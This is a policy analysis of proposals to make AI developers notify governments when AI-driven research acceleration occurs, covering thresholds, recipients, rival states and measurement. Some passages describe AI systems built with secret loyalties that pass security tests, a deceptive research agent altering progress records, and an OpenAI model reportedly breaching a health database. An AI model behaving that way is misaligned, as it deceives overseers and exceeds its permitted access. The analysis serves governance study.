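A reporting rule lets a company proceed unless officials stop it, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait for their approval. Amodei's legislative principles come close to licensing without requiring approval for everything. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, or if the model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest values for them.

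The Institute for Security and Technology's comments on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release show why it matters whether developers can proceed when the government hasn't acted. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would depend on CAISI having enough staff. If developers needed a licence, a staff shortage would instead delay them, including the careful ones. A licence required only for release would also not address AI research automation, which mostly happens earlier.

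The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a much longer delay, holding off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The group's more recent post, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests starting with American companies and then seeking agreement abroad. It claims that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to pace their work. One reader commented on the post that no existing law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If that reader is right, Congress would have to grant the authority well before any notice arrived.

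Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a ban, a company that reported building a prohibited system would be confessing to a violation, so the government would need inspectors to find such systems. Officials could still use earlier reports to judge how close a company was to building one.

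### Who decides, and what rivals would do

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence needed | Is the response automatic? | Rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Governments, by agreement | Size of training runs and location of chips | Yes, above the agreed size | Same limits, with mutual checks |
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | No | International effort |
| Institute for Progress | Officials, using CAISI's guidelines | A threshold set in advance | No, officials consider moving resources | Chip controls and talks with China |
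| Amodei, waiting period | Law sets the wait, agency may extend it | The new model is much more capable | Yes | Chip controls and coordination with other states |
| Amodei, capability thresholds | Agency such as CAISI | Capability past a threshold without matching safety | No, but regulators could block the model | Chip controls and coordination with other states |
| Casar–Sanders bill | Congress | The system is superintelligent | Yes, permanently | A US law would not bind them |

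Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing it. A rule that froze the current order would benefit the leader. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay by calling for mandatory rules, arguing that a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public. Lawmakers would still have to ensure that the thresholds did not favour whoever helped write them.

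The harder problem is a rival state that doesn't slow down. Barnett thinks lasting restraint requires international verification, since a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That would help only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

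The Institute for Progress wants to gain time by extending the American lead over China, which it puts at about eight months. It estimates that tighter controls on chips, together with measures against copying and theft, might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. American companies could then move resources away from automated research without falling behind. But China would see a two-year lead as the destabilizing kind that notification is supposed to help prevent, and might respond by racing harder or refusing inspections.

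Neither government welcomed the September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The United States has since agreed to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could carry a warning that a company had crossed a threshold, but neither country could use it to check what the other's companies were doing.

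### False alarms and gaming

The main objection to a fixed trigger is that it could fire at the wrong time. The Institute for Progress notes that in August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had raised the trend in AI capabilities, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A trigger might have fired if it relied on Anthropic's measurements but not if it relied on Epoch's. A false alarm could delay useful products, help a competitor and make officials slower to react to the next alarm.

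Companies could also avoid the trigger. If the wait applied only to models much more capable than their predecessors, a developer could introduce a series of improvements, each too small to trigger it. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, which the wait allows. The institute admits that a rule allowing some kinds of training only for improving alignment (making models behave as intended) may be impossible to verify, even in principle. thezvi worries that companies could game the risk assessments Amodei wants, and cites Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as a warning.

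Careful drafting could solve some of these problems. Regulators could compare each new model with the best one from a year earlier, so that small improvements would add up. They could require two independent measurements before imposing anything burdensome, and use embedded evaluators to check how a company was really using its chips. A short wait could start automatically and end unless officials found a reason to extend it. That would give officials time to decide how to respond to a real alarm, while limiting the delay from a false one to a matter of weeks.

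Another reply, based on Barnett's argument, is that wrongly allowing research is worse than wrongly restricting it, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot undo the creation of a dangerous model. Taken alone, this would justify stopping almost any research with even a small chance of being dangerous. It is a more persuasive case for a 60-day wait than for a pause of several years, during which the benefits forgone and the chance of a rival overtaking would both grow.

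### Common ground with the case for reporting

People who want a prepared response also want better information, because no trigger works without it. Barnett calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI Futures Project describes verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power as "a promising first step" towards pacing.

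The Institute for Progress speaks favourably of the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026. The bill would require a report if an internal model had, "when unprompted", demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. This is close to a legal duty to notify, but "unprompted" could leave a large gap. Staff normally tell models what to work on, so a company might argue that the bill did not cover a model that had doubled the company's rate of progress under instruction.

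The institute disagrees with Chan and colleagues about how companies should disclose figures that would reveal an acceleration, such as how much research they delegate to AI. Chan and colleagues would have policymakers consider a duty to report this information. The institute wants companies to publish it voluntarily, and would legally require public disclosure mainly for risk management. But the institute's thresholds may depend on those same figures. Unless CAISI's staff inside a company could obtain them, officials might be unable to tell whether the company had crossed a threshold.

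## The case against relying on notification

Critics doubt that telling a government makes everyone safer, an assumption shared by people who mainly want information and people who want a prepared response. Some think nobody can define the event well enough to require reporting it. Others fear that a confidential notice would give the lead to whoever runs the government, or that a rival state would find out and respond with theft, sabotage or a faster programme of its own.

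### A gradual change with no obvious starting line

A duty to notify needs an event to trigger it, and some researchers see only a long, gradual trend. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, says developers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Researchers have also tried to get models to train and improve other AI systems, but he says these attempts have brought only minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies that companies are now much closer to those leaps.

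The companies do not agree on what event they would be reporting either. Some use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help AI gives in improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Under the first definition, every leading developer should have notified its government years ago. The second would let a company avoid notifying as long as a handful of people still approved the work of thousands of agents. If lawmakers left the choice open, governments would receive notices about everything from anxious companies and none from confident ones.

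In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, opposes, for now, safety and security standards for automated research. He thinks officials would probably design them badly and make matters worse. He also expects any safety policy in such a new field to be ambiguous. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had helped to debug its own training, a group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball took no side, but pointed out that no trusted institution existed to settle the dispute.

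Ball nevertheless favours transparency. He wants private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, to check companies' claims and send the government tailored reports on what automated research means for national security, competition and jobs. He compares these organisations to financial auditors, whose fees he says average under 0.10 per cent of a public company's revenue. He suggests that insurers might require such checks, and discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. His case for reporting doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Even in his most conservative scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one to two months instead of every three to four.

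Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University is less worried about the danger. *AI as Normal Technology*, his 2025 paper with Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a capability from the products people build with it and the slow spread of those products. On this view, a company could double the pace of invention without its power growing nearly as fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says he is "not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement", but he limits his view to a world without a discontinuity. Notification would be one way to find out that one had begun. The 2025 paper supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and the reporting of harmful incidents.

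Outright opposition to reporting comes from people who reject any new requirement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "hands-off" camp that opposes all government requirements on AI companies, even tests of whether a model could help make weapons, because they might slow innovation and let China win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. That argument is strong against an expensive licence but weaker against a report that only the largest developers must file.

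Someone can oppose a slowdown without opposing reports. President Trump has rejected a slowdown but signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the vagueness by attaching the duty to a measured rise in a company's rate of progress, whether or not anyone calls it self-improvement. Companies would still argue about how to measure the rise, but an auditor could check the method. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, notes that experts disagree about where research automation will lead and that current evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It concludes that better transparency could supply useful evidence, but that the first legal mandates do not focus on the relevant indicators.

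Sceptics also have a reason to want such figures. Field (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers, writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that leading companies often claim in public to be on track for recursive self-improvement. Anyone who suspects that these claims are marketing should want the companies to repeat them in a document that carries penalties for false statements.

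A loosely worded threshold can also produce a definite answer. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic warned investors on 2 November 2026 that it might soon reach its threshold. Eight days later, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the company indicated that the threshold should be considered reached. Securities law also rests on a loose test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Vagueness is therefore a weak reason to have no duty to notify, though it is a good reason not to rely on one notice whose meaning each company decides for itself.

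### Handing the lead to the government

The government has the power to coerce a company that holds the capability, but until the company notifies someone, officials may not know that there is anything worth taking. From the notice, they learn what exists, who has it and when to act. If it goes only to the president's staff, a few people could demand exclusive access to the model, classify its existence and forbid the company's employees to discuss it. Officials who already command the army and the police would then also control the company's lead in AI.

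Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this could be dangerous even in an established democracy. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

- A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
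- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots passed security tests and later took part in a coup.
- A few senior officials or executives could keep for themselves systems with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

Research automation most directly affects exclusive access to advanced AI. If a company's internal models improve quickly, whoever controls them has capabilities that no court, newspaper or opposition party can match or even examine. A secret notice to the executive branch would give the president's circle that access, either alongside the company's executives or in their place.

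A government could take over the lead without any conspiracy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such a project might use the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips into a single government site. News that a private company had passed its automation threshold would give the project's supporters an obvious occasion to start it.

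Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with today's lightly regulated market. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime as high under a national project and medium under the market. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under the market, because a central project could keep dangerous models from spreading. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both. These are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour an international halt over either arrangement. Still, the comparison suggests that nationalisation would reduce some dangers but increase others, including the danger of a destabilising lead.

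Not notifying the government carries a similar risk, because it leaves the lead with the company's unelected executives. Like officials, they could build secret loyalties into AI systems or keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend more government oversight of AI projects, rules for the government's own use of AI, and sharing frontier systems with several parties. Their argument is about concentrated access, which notification can reduce if the notice goes to people who can check one another.

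In the United States that would mean notifying Congress as well as the executive. The rules on covert operations provide a precedent. Under them, a president who wants to keep an operation exceptionally secret may limit the initial notice to eight congressional leaders from both parties. For research automation, the company should notify Congress directly, at the same time as it notifies the executive. If the executive were responsible for passing the notice on, it could withhold it to hide the news.

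From January, Democratic leaders in Congress will have political reasons to question what a Republican White House does with such information. The minority leaders on the list matter more when one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress. They cannot give orders to agencies, but they can ask questions that officials have to answer, and they would notice if a company that had sent them a warning suddenly stopped communicating.

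Lawmakers could also separate notice from access. An official who knows that a model exists still needs access to it before using it to plan a campaign or break into a rival's network. The law could let officials test the model and prepare defences while requiring separate authority, with notice to Congress, for any other government use. An executive willing to break the law could ignore that limit, but other people would witness the violation.

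These measures answer the objection only if Congress remains independent and its members understand what they read. A confidential notice to the executive alone does not answer it, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to notify a single government entity was close to that kind of notice. If the executive is itself the likely source of danger, such a notice could be worse than no notice at all.

Sharing the news among branches of one government does not reassure anyone abroad either. The Chinese government may find a capability more threatening if the US government knows about it than if only a company does, because a government can turn it to military use sooner.

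### What a rival might do with the news

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Other states would have reason to stop the project because a rival that kept control of a vastly superior system could dictate terms to everyone else, and if the rival lost control, the system could endanger everyone. They could begin with espionage, then corrupt training data or quietly degrade a training run, then openly attack power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

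Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state should expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The rival's beliefs therefore matter as much as what the company has built, and a leaked notice could change those beliefs quickly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is most concerned about what it calls an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research that AI merely assists. It notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would be far short of that. But a foreign intelligence service that obtained a two-line notice reading "we have crossed our threshold" could not tell whether the company had doubled its pace or begun an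 intelligence recursion, and might assume the latter.

Rivals might also infer the news without seeing the document, for example if guards appear at a data centre or a government suddenly tightens controls on chip exports. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. This complicates the proposal by Stix and colleagues that governments protect companies' data centres in return for reports, because rivals using satellite images may be unable to distinguish protection against thieves from preparation for a race.

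Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People in a simplified game have no advisers, allies or armies, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a state is to react this way. It does suggest that a government should not tell a rival it is losing without also giving the rival some reason to hold back.

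*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would in turn promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A badly handled notice could therefore leave governments with less information than they had before.

This objection holds only if the notice would add substantially to what rivals already know, which is doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report. If each of 200 readers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent, and adding 20 readers in government would raise it to about 20 per cent. The real increase could be larger, because officials may be more attractive targets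 for spies than the average employee. A notice from Anthropic stating only that the crossing had happened would reveal nothing new, because the company has already disclosed this in a public filing.

Secrecy can also destabilise a race. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a pause to a maximum, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high, when racing is no longer a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

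Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed and both firms keep to that pace, until one of them secretly moves to full speed. Each month it gains half a month of full-speed development on its rival. If the rival can't see the results for six months, the lead grows to three months of full-speed work. If the delay is one month, the lead is only about two weeks, and cheating is less tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark names trust and transparency as the two things a successful slowdown among rival firms needs.

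The same reasoning applies to sabotage. Barnett and Scher think a world of mutual threats is stable only if states can see one another's projects clearly, since otherwise they have to guess. Hendrycks and colleagues also want transparency, so that states do not attack data centres that only serve customers. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

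None of these arguments supports telling only the home government. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival must be able to observe the other side, and a confidential notice to Washington does not shorten the delay for Beijing. The home government would have to pass on at least part of the news, and the rival would need some way to check it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. They call this idea speculative. Even when both sides can see each other clearly, the model predicts that they will race if they consider the risk of disaster low.

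The possibility of a leak is therefore a reason to control what a notice contains and how it is delivered. A company can leave out training methods, model weights and the location of its computing clusters, and deliver the most sensitive passages in person. Regular reports also help. Anyone who detects an unscheduled message from one company's chief executive to the White House will know that something has happened, but they would learn nothing from the arrival of a report that every large developer files each quarter.

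### Choosing the recipients

Sending the notice to more recipients makes it harder for one group to exploit but easier for a spy to obtain. The way to limit both risks is to give different recipients different parts of the notice. The table shows one such arrangement for the United States.

| Recipient | What it would receive | What it could do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The full technical notice | Check the claim and test the model | It answers to the executive |
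| Agency that defends government networks | The model's hacking abilities and the kinds of flaw it finds | Repair vulnerable systems | Officials might keep the flaws for offensive use |
| Leaders of both parties in Congress | A short notice on the same day, with a list of all recipients | Question the executive and prepare legislation | Leaks, and a lack of technical staff |
| A state body such as Cal OES | The fact and date of the notice | Keep a record outside federal control | Weaker protection against foreign spies |
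| Independent verifier | The evidence behind the claim | Settle disputes about what the figures mean | Capture by the industry that pays it |
| Other governments | A statement from the home government, with some means of checking it | Avoid acting on rumour | They might speed up their own programmes |

The list of recipients in Congress's copy is important because it lets congressional leaders know that CAISI received the full notice. They can then ask to see it, and officials cannot claim that it never arrived. The network agency's copy can leave out how the model works, because its staff need to know little beyond what to repair.

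Foreign governments should hear shortly after domestic recipients. If the home government told them before CAISI had checked the company's figures, a mistaken claim could start the race that everyone wanted to avoid. If it waited until it had posted guards at the data centre, rivals might already have drawn their own conclusions. It should therefore send its statement before taking any visible measure, and could use the planned hotline between the United States and China. The statement should say whether people still direct the research, since Hendrycks and colleagues' whole argument depends on that difference.

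Changing who receives the notice does not help when the state itself runs the programme in secret, because neither the developer nor the executive has an interest in sending it. SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts could leave California uninformed too. Congress would have to learn of the programme through its control of spending and its intelligence committees, or from an employee willing to report it.

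## Whether a developer would recognise the crossing and report it promptly

Choosing the right recipients for a notice doesn't help if the developer doesn't know it has anything to report. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which went from finding no sustained doubling of its rate of progress to treating its automation threshold as reached within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. It made both statements publicly, but in documents meant for customers and investors, and it admitted that it had recognised earlier accelerations only after they happened.

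### Seven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with a system card concluding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same card. The conclusion alone would have reassured an official, but the estimate would have made them want to know when the next one was due.

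On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, which it had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In one, Anthropic warned that with AI contributing to its research, the technology could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Investors could not tell from this warning whether the danger was weeks or years away.

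Anthropic was much more specific a week later, writing in an amendment dated 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Enter.co's *Anthropic: su IA ya está cerca de mejorarse a sí misma* (2026) reports that the company based this on internal estimates and expectations about future models rather than on its current models. Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously failed to identify, or to appreciate, a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.

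The company amended the prospectus again on 10 November. According to Playtech.ro, which retells a Gizmodo report, the new version indicates that the threshold should be considered already reached. The site describes this as a precaution based partly on estimates of future models, and not necessarily on a recent discovery. Anthropic's definition allows for this because it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

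Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) links to a TechCrunch article under a headline describing Anthropic as very close to "self-building AI". The acceleration test does not require self-building AI. Playtech.ro notes no evidence that Anthropic has built a system that can improve itself autonomously.

Anthropic informed the US government only in the narrow sense that the SEC is part of it. SEC staff review a prospectus to check whether investors are getting the information they need, and have no role in preparing the country for faster AI research. None of these accounts mentions a notice to CAISI or any other safety body, and Anthropic's policy did not require one. Officials at those bodies could read the amendment when everyone else could, if they knew to look for it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*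 (2026) covers the 10 November amendment in some detail, including the share price and $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, but does not mention the threshold.

Governments can't count on another company making a similar disclosure. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that leaves a material fact out of its prospectus. A developer that isn't selling shares has no prospectus to amend, so it lacks this reason to disclose.

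Investors may also welcome news that would alarm a security official. In a commentary on the October prospectus, thezvi describes "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A company therefore has reason to sound close to that goal to investors and far from it to regulators. Officials would be safer asking for the estimates behind a company's conclusion, so they could judge for themselves.

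The estimates would also have alerted governments sooner. If the law had required notice of a 50 per cent rise in the rate of progress, Anthropic's estimate would have triggered that notice by 22 September, 49 days before the company treated its threshold as reached.

### Why a doubling is hard to see

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

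Much of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR instead compared the company with its own past. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. Any help from AI tools during those years would make it look smaller.

The result also depends on which models and tests an analyst includes. METR's figure of 1.9 times comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls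 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A company could therefore defend a claim that it had crossed a threshold of 2, or that it had not, without misstating any figure.

People outside the company had even less evidence. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump when the Mythos models arrived. That argument fails once the analysis includes internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. The internal models also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic gave in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. The difference may help explain why, in August, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration.

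Even a company that is sure it has sped up may not know why. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate, the extra 0.9 would be about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. But Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. A company that doubled its pace then might have concluded that AI caused too little of the speed-up for it to count, even though its lead over rivals would have grown just as quickly.

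A rate also takes time to measure. Suppose a company's index normally rises by one point a month, and any model's score could be wrong by up to two points. On 1 January the pace doubles. Models finished on 1 February and 1 March score one and two points above the old trend, differences that error could explain. The company can rule out error only when a model finished on 1 April scores three points above the trend. By then it has made six months of ordinary progress in three, and it still doesn't know whether the faster pace will last.

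These problems make it more plausible that Anthropic really did miss earlier accelerations. Specialists also misjudged the latest acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After reading the results alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

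Recognising capabilities late is a general problem with new models. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may not discover some emergent capabilities until after it has deployed a model. Such a delay would also make a company late to recognise how much the model could speed up its research.

### What the companies measure

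*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) found that leading AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of their models' improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. The companies choose which figures to publish, and those figures measure quite different things.

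| Measure | Reported figure | What it captures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Work that Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt, under supervision | Shows nothing about how fast models improve |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026, by OpenAI's account | Ability to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | A single milestone cannot show a trend |
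| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average, by mid-2026 | Volume of output | More code need not mean better models |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times, in October 2026 | How much faster staff feel they work | Informal polls, answered with little effort |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Results of the research as a whole | Favours tasks that are easy to check, and takes months to read |

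Anthropic's employees estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity, while METR measured less than a doubling in progress. The employees' estimates came from polls Anthropic ran on Slack, which METR treats as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the eightfold figure for code as an example of AI accelerating development, but that figure has the same limit.

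The share of research that Claude leads seems closer to what a government would want to know. According to the Los Angeles Times, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt". But an official who relied on this measure would have noticed the acceleration late. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been faster since October 2025, but five months later, in March 2026, Claude still led only about 1 per cent of research.

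METR's interviews suggest that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and that the models do not yet contribute much of importance entirely on their own. AI can therefore speed up a company's research considerably while people still lead nearly all of it. A duty to notify that was triggered only by autonomous work would miss this stage.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's milestone counts as the crossing. OpenAI defined its AI "intern" by the kind of task the system could do, and said that people still set the research priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither title, "intern" or "researcher", shows whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before.

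Productivity polls and the share of work done by AI can change within weeks, while the capability index shows whether faster work has produced better models. An official who received all three each quarter could respond to a jump in the first two by requesting an early reading of the index. If the index stayed on its old trend, the company would probably have hit a new bottleneck rather than crossed a threshold.

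AI systems may also influence the measurements. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. The same access might let a compromised or deceptive agent alter the records the company uses to calculate its rate of progress. At least one figure a company reports should therefore come from tests that people run and score without the agents' help.

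### What OpenAI's Medicare incident shows about delay

A breach in Australia gives some idea of how long a developer can take to recognise an event and then to report it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached the country's health-system database. The model reportedly gained access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

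The government therefore learned of the breach after 84 days. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI discovered it, because the earliest possible date of discovery is 1 August. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it discovered the breach. A legal deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days, could have shortened only the delay between discovery and notification.

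One could argue that OpenAI would take at least as long to report a crossing. A breach leaves a dated record, and the owner of the database may notice it independently. If a company can still overlook the breach for more than six weeks, it could presumably overlook a doubling of the rate of progress for longer, since the doubling has no obvious date and no victim to complain.

Companies watch their rate of progress far more closely than any one action by one agent. They plan product launches and spend billions on chips based on how quickly they expect their models to improve. A stray intrusion may be one entry among millions in an agent's logs. Senior managers could therefore suspect an acceleration well before their security staff found a breach, and then argue for weeks about whether the acceleration was real.

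The second delay is the better guide to what would happen after a crossing. Once OpenAI knew about the breach, it still had to establish what the model had done, decide whom to tell and get someone to approve the message. A company reporting an acceleration would have to do much the same, and would also reveal commercial secrets. It could save time by agreeing on the recipient and format in advance.

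An incident is poor evidence of whether a company has crossed a threshold. A model may break into a database because someone gave it a badly designed task, even if the company's research is moving no faster than usual, and models that double a company's rate of progress may never misbehave. A run of incidents inside a company's own research systems would be more informative, since it might mean that agents were doing more of the work with less supervision. Officials could then ask for the company's latest capability index, since the incidents alone would not show how fast the research was moving.

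### Employees who report what the company does not

If a company misses a crossing or decides not to report it, an employee might tell the authorities instead. SB 53 protects some employees who do so. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that the protection depends on who the employee is and what they report.

Any employee may report a violation of the law if they have reasonable cause to believe that one occurred. This includes violations of SB 53 itself, such as making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or not following the company's published framework. Covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It is unclear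 whether this group includes most people whose work involves safety or only a small team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

Suppose an engineer who trains models sees that progress has doubled and knows that managers have decided not to tell anyone. If the company promised in its legally required framework to test for this, failing to test is a violation that the engineer can safely report. If it made no such promise, the doubling breaks no law. The engineer would then be protected only if they were a covered employee and had good reason to expect one of the disasters listed in SB 53, not just a general imbalance between the company and everyone else. A member of the safety team is more likely to be covered but may never see the training data that reveal the doubling.

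An employee who does qualify can report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The employee's report could still be the first time any official hears of the acceleration.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on what it has done about the report, and inform its board every quarter. The channel could correct an honest mistake, such as managers failing to notice what an engineer had seen. It is less useful if the company has deliberately decided to stay silent, particularly if the board agrees.

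The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every five seconds in its third quarter, based on the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi reports. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because an employee can claim damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. SB 53 also makes the case easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. It also does not protect outside evaluators, whether they make a report themselves or take part in a government investigation. These contractors and evaluators are the outsiders most likely to have studied a company's rate of progress.

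### Outside auditors

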